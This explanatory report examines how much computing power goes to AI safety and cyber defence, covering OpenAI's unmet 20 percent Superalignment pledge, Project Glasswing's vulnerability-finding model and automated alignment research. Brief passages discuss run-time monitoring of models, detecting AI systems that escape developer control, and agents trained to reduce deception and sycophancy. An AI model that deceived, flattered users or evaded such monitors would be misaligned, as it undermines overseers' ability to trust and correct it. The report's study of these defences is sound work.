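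Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent, has over 220,000 processors. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, Colossus 1 is about 40 times as large as Isambard-AI. The real ratio is probably higher, because some of the processors are newer than the H100. Anthropic could match all of Isambard-AI by moving less than half a percent of its compute to safety research, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the company's total at the end of 2025.

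The table shows how long each machine would take to do a given amount of work. The last row assumes that chips sustain a fifth of their 8-bit peak, which is plausible for training with 16-bit numbers.

| Work | H100-equivalent hours | All of Isambard-AI | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.8 hours | 3 minutes |
| Largest Sovereign AI award | 1 million | 8 days | 4.5 hours |
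| Training run of 10^26 operations | 70 million | 18 months | 13 days |

Even the smallest of these awards is enough for useful experiments on existing models. Training takes about six operations for each of a model's weights and each token, a word or piece of a word, that it processes. Suppose a researcher wants to retrain a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens, to see whether a safety method survives the change. This takes

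6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations,

or about 300 hours on one H100 at the same sustained speed. A Gateway award would pay for roughly 30 such runs, enough to compare several methods and repeat each one.

Researchers might want to train a very large model from scratch, using 10^26 operations, to see how deception or other dangerous behaviour develops as the model learns. On Isambard-AI they would need every processor for 18 months, during which nobody else could use the machine.

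### Whether public chips help safety

A fair criticism of programmes open to every field is that they mostly support general progress. The first NAIRR round had safety as its theme and still supported work on crop pests, and safety is now part of one focus area among 13. In Britain, a single start-up can receive 100 times as many computing hours as a Gateway project. The programmes probably do little harm, because mapping permafrost does not make AI more dangerous and Isambard-AI is too small to advance the most capable models much. To do much more for safety, they would need to reserve hours for it or run more calls for safety research, which would leave fewer hours for other fields.

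Public computers are also falling further behind industry's. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of such models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from universities. Britain plans to spend £1 billion on expanding its public compute twentyfold in five years. If training compute kept doubling every five months, it would grow roughly 4,000-fold over the same period. Companies may be unable to sustain that rate, but the world's stock of AI compute would still grow more than 240-fold if it kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025.

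The paper replies that academics often respond to limited resources with ideas that others later apply at scale. That is a good argument for using public machines to try many safety methods at small scale. But someone still has to test the promising ones on the largest models, and at present only the companies that own those models can.

For some research, access to a model matters more than the chips to run it. Researchers can run a downloadable model on a public machine and examine all its weights, but access to a closed model requires its owner's permission. OpenAI's credits for NAIRR let researchers query its models and study the answers, which is enough for many tests of behaviour. Interpretability research, which looks for the causes of that behaviour inside the model, needs the weights or other internal access.

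Researchers may also lack the skills or funding to use public computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* questions whether researchers at poorer institutions know how to use the national machines. Bruch describes training and user support as central to the new NAIRR centre, and California's law requires CalCompute to include staff who can help users. Neither measure pays the researchers themselves. Britain's Gateway route provides no money either, so a team that wins 10,000 hours on Isambard-AI has to fund its salaries from another source.

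## 2023–2024: Companies pledge a share of their compute

Safety research on the largest models depends mainly on the companies that own them. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to set aside part of its compute for one kind of safety research. Less than a year later it disbanded the team it had created for the work, and then disagreed with its critics about what it had promised.

### The Superalignment team

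Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its job was to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Existing training methods rely on people to judge what a model does, and Sutskever and Leike expected these methods to fail once people could no longer judge reliably. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

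They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. They would first need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, for instance by having other AI systems help assess its work. They would also need to test their methods, partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.

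OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote that 20 percent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). If OpenAI had half as much compute in July 2023 as Epoch AI estimates for the end of that year, a fifth of it would have been about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice the size of Isambard-AI, and about 400 H100-equivalents per person for a team of 25.

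### Refused requests

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune, based on about half a dozen sources, that the Superalignment team never got close to that amount. The team received a much smaller share in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reassessments, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

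Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. In May 2024 he and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

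Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike made the central complaint under his own name, so the claim of a shortage is well supported.

The team's actual share is much less certain. One of Kahn's sources mentioned "1% or 2%", but only as an example of how OpenAI might have scheduled the compute in the early years. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026 reportedly put the share at 1 to 2 percent, but this is unconfirmed. The investigation also covered wider doubts about Altman's trustworthiness, including those in memos that Sutskever and other staff had compiled, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

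Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers who work beside the people training a model may find its problems sooner. But the move also makes the pledge harder to check, because there is no longer a separate team whose chip-hours can be counted.

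### What OpenAI later said it had promised

On 22 July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company was upholding the commitment, which he said covered "multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended it to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) reported that Altman publicly repeated the pledge as "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts.

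The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon. Its opening paragraph tied the compute to the new team's effort, but later Sutskever and Leike assigned it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said they expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore have given some of it to other teams without breaking its pledge.

It is much harder to read the announcement as a promise about safety in general. It described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

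As people repeated the promise, it also became less clear what the 20 percent was a share of. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date". The senators asked about 20 percent of the company's computing resources, and Bloomberg and PetaPixel described the pledge in similar terms. A reader of those accounts would reasonably expect the safety allocation to grow with the company.

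### How much 20 percent could mean

Suppose OpenAI had one unit of compute in July 2023 and tripled it every year until July 2027. The growth rate is an assumption, though it fits the company's early record. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives OpenAI's data-centre capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If growth is continuous, the company has 3ᵗ units after t years, and its total use over the four years is

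∫₀⁴ 3ᵗ dt = (3⁴ − 1) / ln 3 ≈ 72.8 unit-years,

where a unit-year is the starting amount of compute running for one year. A fifth of the starting stock, held for four years, comes to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 unit-years.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent a year for four years. The table compares these two readings with 20 percent of a growing total.

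| Reading of the pledge | Compute for safety (unit-years) | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the starting stock, for four years | 0.2 | 0.3 percent |
| A fifth of the starting stock, for four years | 0.8 | 1.1 percent |
| A fifth of current compute, for four years | 14.6 | 20 percent |

The most generous reading gives safety research 73 times as much compute as the least generous. The percentages depend on how the company's compute grows. If it grew in yearly steps, from 1 unit to 3, 9 and then 27, a fifth of the starting stock would be 2 percent of the total. Tripling each year is a cautious assumption, because Friar's figures measure electrical power and newer chips do more work per watt. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the share would be 0.4 percent.

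The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI may have meant to include chips it had ordered but not yet received. If those orders brought the total to three times what was running in July 2023, a fifth of that total would be at most 3.3 percent of the compute used over the four years.

The team's percentage of compute is therefore hard to interpret without a date. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a steady allocation of a fifth of its original stock would be 11 percent of the company's compute during the first year and 0.4 percent during the fourth. If the team received 1 or 2 percent before OpenAI disbanded it, that was far below a steady allocation, though the same share in 2026 would be more than a steady allocation required.

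OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the compute at the end. Kahn's source raised this possibility, which makes some sense because the team expected to need vast amounts only after it had built an automated researcher. If so, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge in May 2024, since the four years run until July 2027. But the team was supposed to solve the problem by then, so it would have had little time to use chips that arrived in the final year.

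### A third of the research budget

The day before Kahn's article appeared, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which had first been released as a draft. The paper made a broader demand, calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. It described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but did not estimate how much safety research would be enough.

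The proposal covers more kinds of work than OpenAI's pledge did. It includes alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also methods to reduce bias and defences against cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues argued that developers could not solve these problems just by training bigger models with more computing power, and that some needed breakthroughs. That is a good reason to set the target in money, which can pay for researchers as well as chips.

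A third of a research budget can buy very different amounts of compute. A company might spend $1 billion on research, with $700 million going to chips and $300 million to staff and everything else. A third of that budget gives its safety teams $333 million. If they spend $200 million on staff and $133 million on chips, they get 19 percent of the research compute. If they spend $50 million on staff and $283 million on chips, they get 40 percent.

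Both figures leave out the chips that serve customers. If those chips are half of the company's total, 19 percent of research compute is less than 10 percent of all its compute. The company also sets the price it charges its own teams for a chip-hour. If it doubled that price for the safety team, the same budget would buy half as many chip-hours.

A share of budget and a share of compute may be closer to each other at companies that spend most of their money on chips. Compute now makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis that Gan cites. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher who co-wrote the paper, has since used the same fraction for compute, telling CBS News that companies should spend "like a third" of their computing power on safety research. CBS asked the laboratories it had mentioned what share they actually spend, and none gave a number.

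Hinton doubted that companies would commit compute to safety voluntarily. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he argued that if one large company pulled out of the race, the others would keep going. He was more hopeful about a requirement that applied to all of them. Companies also face commercial pressure. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster, and a manager who gives chips to a safety team gives up some of that growth.

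### What an enforceable pledge has to define

OpenAI's announcement gave a percentage and a time period but left most other terms open. The right-hand column of the table gives one version of the pledge that an outsider could check.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | All H100-equivalent hours the company uses, including on rented chips |
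| Period | Four years, with no schedule | Every quarter |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment, later safety in general | A published list, with rules for work that also improves products |
| Decision-maker | Senior managers, through the ordinary budget | A head of safety, whom only the board can overrule |
| Checker | None named | An outside auditor with access to usage records |

When a company pledges a share of its growing compute, the amount can exceed what its safety team can use. By the end of 2025, a fifth of OpenAI's estimated compute was about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or 14,000 for each member of a team of 25. Few research groups could use that much well unless they hired quickly or automated much of their work. Quarterly minimums prevent a company from leaving all the compute to the final year of its pledge, but they could also encourage a team to run pointless experiments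 to use up its hours. Letting the team carry some unused hours into the next quarter would reduce this waste.

The definition of eligible work is probably the hardest part of a pledge to write. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but a company may need to do that anyway before selling it. If the pledge counts this training, the company can reach its percentage without adding any research. But a pledge that excludes everything with a commercial use may discourage safety methods that companies would readily adopt.

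Who allocates the chips matters even when the percentage is clear. At OpenAI, the team had to ask senior managers for extra chips, and those managers also had to supply products and other research. A head of safety with a guaranteed allocation would not need to persuade them each time. The board could still take chips back in an emergency, but it should have to record the reason and tell the auditor.

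Without an auditor, outsiders learned about the shortage mainly from employees who believed they could lose their jobs or shares for speaking. Even an auditor's finding would have little effect unless someone could act on it. OpenAI made its promise in a blog post, so the Superalignment team could not insist on the chips when managers refused its requests.

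## 2023–2026: Computing power and model access for defenders

AI companies and governments have also given computing power to people who protect software from attack. These defenders look for vulnerabilities, or flaws an intruder could use, and write patches to fix them. A donor can pay for ordinary cloud computing or give credits for running a company's AI models. Permission to use a model can matter more than money, because companies keep some of their most capable models from the public.

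### Why defence needs computing power

Defenders have to look for every flaw in their code, including old code that nobody has read for years, because an attacker can succeed with just one. Having an AI model read the code once is cheap. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) prices Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding vulnerabilities, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading 54 million lines would cost about $13,500. But a model may miss a flaw the first time, or notice it only after comparing distant parts of the code. A hundred readings would cost $1.35 million, excluding the charge for the model's output.

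Defenders also need computing power to check what the model finds. They run the program to confirm that a flaw is real, then run it again with the patch to make sure that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports the computing costs of a 2025 competition in which AI systems did this work. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on queries to language models. The remaining 77 percent paid for other computing, probably largely for running and testing software.

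Biological defence can use computing power to search genetic data. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample, and software must then pick out the few suspicious fragments. This may reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes AI tools that would scan billions of data points for new threats, and urges the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to continue funding them.

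### What a head start is worth

Giving defenders a model early helps only if they finish repairs before attackers have a similar one. Suppose defenders need f days to find a flaw, c to confirm and report it, w to write a patch and d to install it on the affected machines. If attackers get a comparable model L days after defenders do, the flaw remains exposed to it for

max(0, f + c + w + d − L) days.

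IFP estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models trail the leading American ones by about eight months, or 240 days. If finding a flaw takes 30 days, confirming it 60, patching it 14 and installing the patch 60, defenders finish 76 days before the trailing models catch up. If a queue stretches confirmation to 180 days, defenders finish 44 days after the trailing models catch up, and a model that is better at finding flaws would do little to shorten that queue.

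The 14 days for writing a patch comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), which gives it as the average for serious flaws; the lengths of the other stages are illustrative. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. IFP also mentions a 30-day early-access programme run by the US government. Thirty days is enough to begin urgent repairs but much shorter than the customary 90.

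Nobody knows how long a head start will last. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A thief who copied the model's weights could end the head start at once. IFP therefore recommends a government data centre secure enough to hold such models, and cites an estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a trial version. The centre could later run models for defensive programmes.

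### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. After the semifinal, seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final, according to DARPA (2024).

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in real open-source software, which let them measure what the competing systems missed. An ordinary search can't measure this because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent and patched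 25 percent.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws, all for Java programs according to DARPA's slides. The teams found six real flaws in C, a language common in operating systems, but patched none of them. Planted flaws are a better test of how much a system can find, but success on them did not fully carry over to patching real ones.

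Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist, to help teams develop their systems. Each successful task in the final, such as proving or patching a flaw, cost about $152 in computing. To attract people who could use the computing well, DARPA paid $22.5 million in prizes for the semifinal and final, more than 60 times the final's computing bill.

DARPA then offered another $1.4 million to teams that applied their systems to software in use. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and received $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That averages $10,000 per vulnerability. DARPA also arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, which both small projects and attackers can use without an invitation.

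### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

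In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It looked for organisations where losing control of the code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners' results are mostly self-reported. By late May, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities between April and July. Anthropic based the later figure on a survey of a limited number of partners and thought the true impact was at least five times higher. Both totals are counts of flaws found and give little indication of how many the partners fixed.

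Firefox is a more useful example because its maker, Mozilla, fixed the vulnerabilities it found. According to Anthropic, it fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla could act quickly because it controls Firefox's code and can send updates directly to users.

OpenAI has its own programmes for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. IFP groups Daybreak with Glasswing as an effort to patch critical infrastructure before an attack. When OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

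### More reports than repairs

Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes running totals. In May, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures into a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
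|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Over these 164 days, total reports grew by about 21 a day and total patches by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This estimate is rough because Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and some reports may be mistaken. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), several totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates, so the two columns may not be counted in quite the same way.

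Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and notes that users may not have installed it widely, so even the count of 629 patches doesn't measure how much safer users are. The dashboard covers the first three stages of the formula above but not the last.

Most of the delay comes from people's limited time. Security firms check many findings before Anthropic reports them, and maintainers, often volunteers, then have to understand each report and write a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses that used a less capable public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to scan their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster patching largely to the businesses owning the code, since they could change it without going through outside volunteers.

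In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who opt in, without human review. This removes the queue for that review but leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports an early test in which security testers assessed 97 findings rated serious. They judged 85 suitable for reporting, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one invalid. An engineer at the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

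The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. They rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). One project is not enough to establish the scanner's overall accuracy. But a tester may accept a flaw as real when the maintainer, who knows how people use the program, sees no security problem. Since maintainers have to do the work, the curl figures may be the better measure of their burden.

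One in eight reported flaws has been patched, a poor result for a programme that depends on repairing them before attackers catch up. VulnCheck, a security vendor, goes further and calls the wider results a "staggering failure", comparing 37,966 possible flaws with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That comparison is too harsh, because the dashboard lists 629 fixes, almost three times as many, and Anthropic had not reported most of the possible flaws to the maintainers who would fix them.

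One way to avoid the queue is to remove opportunities for attack without finding every flaw. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects, such as features that strangers could reach before proving their identity. After Anthropic reported its findings to OpenSSH, a remote-access program, the maintainers made about 20 percent of the code unreachable to such users, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. A single such change can protect against flaws nobody has found, but somebody still has to test it and persuade users to install it.

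### Who gets access, and why

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Restricting access gains time but excludes most defenders. By June about 200 organisations were in Glasswing or about to join, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Each additional user also gives attackers another possible way to gain access to the model.

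Anthropic responded in October by dividing access into three tiers, according to CNA. The Defense tier covers work such as responding to attacks, and individual maintainers and researchers can apply. The Red Team tier adds authorised tests of an organisation's defences, but only organisations can join. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic vets this tier's members with the US government. Matching permissions to the work is a sensible compromise, though it depends on Anthropic noticing when an approved user uses the access for something else.

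Glasswing's first partners were mostly large companies that could have paid for the model. Including them makes sense because a flaw in Windows or a major cloud service can affect a great many people. The reason for offering firms of that size $100 million in credits is less obvious. Anthropic donated only $4 million to open-source security groups, but a shortage of people to check and fix flaws soon became the main constraint. Split among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, the donation would be less than $6,000 each.

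The scanner may also favour projects that already have enough help. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic intends it for teams that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. This avoids overloading small teams, but the projects with the fewest people may also have the most unrepaired flaws, and they need paid maintainers more than another scan.

Some critics see Glasswing mainly as advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses the objection with a public ledger that contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later check against the details.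 A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw was important.

The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value. In early 2026, its revenue was almost seven times its serving costs. At that ratio, $100 million in credits would take about $15 million of computing to provide, which is roughly seven hours of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure. Even the full $100 million equals only about two days of that spending. The credits cost more than $15 million if Anthropic could have sold the same computing to waiting customers. These figures are a reason to judge the programme by how useful its repairs are, such as a fixed flaw in Firefox, instead of by the size of the donation.

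VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and questioned whether the flaws were as dangerous as the company suggested. The low number could mean either that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders repaired them in time.

### Proposals for faster defence

In 2026 IFP recommended a larger programme, Operation Patchlight, which would give AI security tools and free compute to defenders of critical infrastructure. Over three years, AI companies, maintainers and industry would work together to find and patch flaws in open-source code, and perhaps later in private code. Including maintainers from the start might avoid some of Glasswing's backlog, if the programme also pays for their time.

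A second proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure open-source code into Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors. Like the OpenSSH change, this could remove whole classes of flaws at once. IFP suggests securing the most important code libraries by 2030, too late for the head start it expects to end in 2026. But it also estimates that AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months, so defenders will face new models long after that.

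IFP's biological recommendations rely much less on computing, which can help find a new pathogen but can't manufacture masks. They include $80 million a year for a federal early-warning system that would sequence samples from travellers, hospitals and wastewater. Companies that make DNA would have to screen customers and orders, and the government would stockpile respirators and medicines. IFP argues that AI helps biological attackers more than defenders because attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders need factories and physical equipment.

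IFP also proposes moving compute within AI companies if automated research becomes too risky. It expects resilience to reduce the need for this, since a society that can withstand more attacks can tolerate more capable models before it has to slow their development. Resilience works best against threats that defenders understand. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes detailed suggestions for cyber and biological resilience, but says the agenda for AI systems that escape their developers' control is less developed. It suggests ways to detect such systems and shut them down, and says the whole field needs to do much more work on them.

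## 2024–2026: What more compute buys in safety research

Glasswing soon ran short of people to check and repair flaws, and safety research could reach a similar limit. If so, extra chips will achieve less than one would expect from safety research's share of computing power.

AI researchers seem to worry less about compute than the public debate implies. *Resource Democratization*, the peer-reviewed version of a survey by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that its more than 500 respondents were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. Academics and industry researchers mostly gave similar answers. But the survey is older and did not single out safety. People also tend to choose projects that fit the chips they have, so someone who never planned a large experiment may not notice a shortage. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which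 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four AI chips at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. By comparison, OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have come to about 400 chips per person.

### What different projects need

Theory and policy work needs little computing. A mathematician studying when a trained system would pursue goals can work on a laptop, and so can a lawyer drafting reporting rules. Some experiments also need little. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety data that the models generate themselves, used two H100s for all its experiments. At the price Epoch AI assumed for 2024, renting both for a month would cost less than $3,000.

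In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed 1,601 ways to train small, freely downloadable models to behave better. Each method got about half an hour of training on an H200, which has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed. The training took about 800 chip-hours in total, not counting the compute used for tests or to run the agents. One Gateway award on Isambard-AI would cover this training 12 times over.

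Chen and colleagues also worked on two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. For each, 12 agents had eight H100s apiece for a week:

12 × 8 × 168 hours = 16,128 H100-hours.

This is 20 times the compute used to train all the small models combined. Renting it would cost about $31,000, which a Gateway award would not cover.

Interpretability research on the largest models can need about as much compute. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so recording what happens inside a trillion-weight model as it reads 10 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 operations. That is about 14,000 H100-hours if the chips sustain a fifth of their 8-bit peak. Analysing the recordings would take additional compute.

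Run-time monitoring, in which a second model checks the first as it works, takes more compute as the number of users grows. Suppose the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the model it checks, and half of a company's compute goes to inference. Checking everything would then take 5 percent of the company's compute, as much as all safety research gets in Gan's reference case. For a company with OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025, that is about 87,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 16 Isambard-AIs. Monitoring is part of operating a model more than it is research, but it needs the same chips. A large compute share therefore matters most for monitoring and for experiments on very large models.

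### How researchers and compute combine

Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with a constant-elasticity formula. A simple version for research is

output = (0.5/L + 0.5/C)^(−1),

where L is research labour and C is compute, both as multiples of their present amounts. At L = C = 1, output is 1. Doubling compute alone gives (0.5 + 0.25)^(−1) = 1.33, a gain of a third. However large C becomes, the first term stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

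The elasticity in this formula is one half. If chips became 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a team minimizing its costs would use only about 5 percent more chips per researcher. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can raise output. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding compute alone can keep raising output without limit. With an elasticity of 2, doubling compute raises output by 46 percent.

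Experts disagree about which case describes AI research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* describes a dispute over whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks a shortage of compute might not slow this process until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if labour and compute are complements, progress will stall for lack of chips. Both are discussing plentiful AI labour and scarce chips, the reverse of a safety team with plentiful chips and few people. But the formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so unlimited labour with C = 1 also gives an output of at most 2.

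The gain from more compute depends as much on how much a team already has as on the elasticity. With a fifth of the compute in the balanced case, a team produces 0.33 of the balanced output, and doubling its compute raises that to 0.57, a gain of 71 percent. With five times the balanced amount, doubling compute adds only 9 percent. OpenAI's Superalignment team was probably closer to the first situation, while a team with more chips than it can use is in the second.

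AI agents change this result because they turn compute into labour. Suppose a team has K units of compute, spends A of them on running agents, and gets k units of labour from each. Labour is then L = 1 + kA, and the compute left for experiments is C = K − A. Output is highest when

1 + kA = √k × (K − A),

provided that K is large enough for agents to be worth running at all. The table gives the highest output for two values of k.

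| Total compute (K) | People only | Weaker agents (k = 0.1) | Stronger agents (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 5.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 12.7 | 50.5 |

Even the weaker agents remove the limit on output, although they are not worth running until compute has more than tripled. With the stronger agents, output eventually grows almost in proportion to compute. These figures assume that agents can do everything a researcher does.

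### Agents with a score to improve

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave agents problems with a clear measure of success. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem the Superalignment team had studied, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered,

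(P − P_weak) / (P_best − P_weak),

where P is its performance after training by the weak model, P_weak is the weak model's own performance, and P_best is what the stronger model achieves when it learns from correct answers.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. On tasks they had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was one early trial of one method, but it is a reason not to judge safety progress by small models alone.

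In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported on a more practical task. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could not use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

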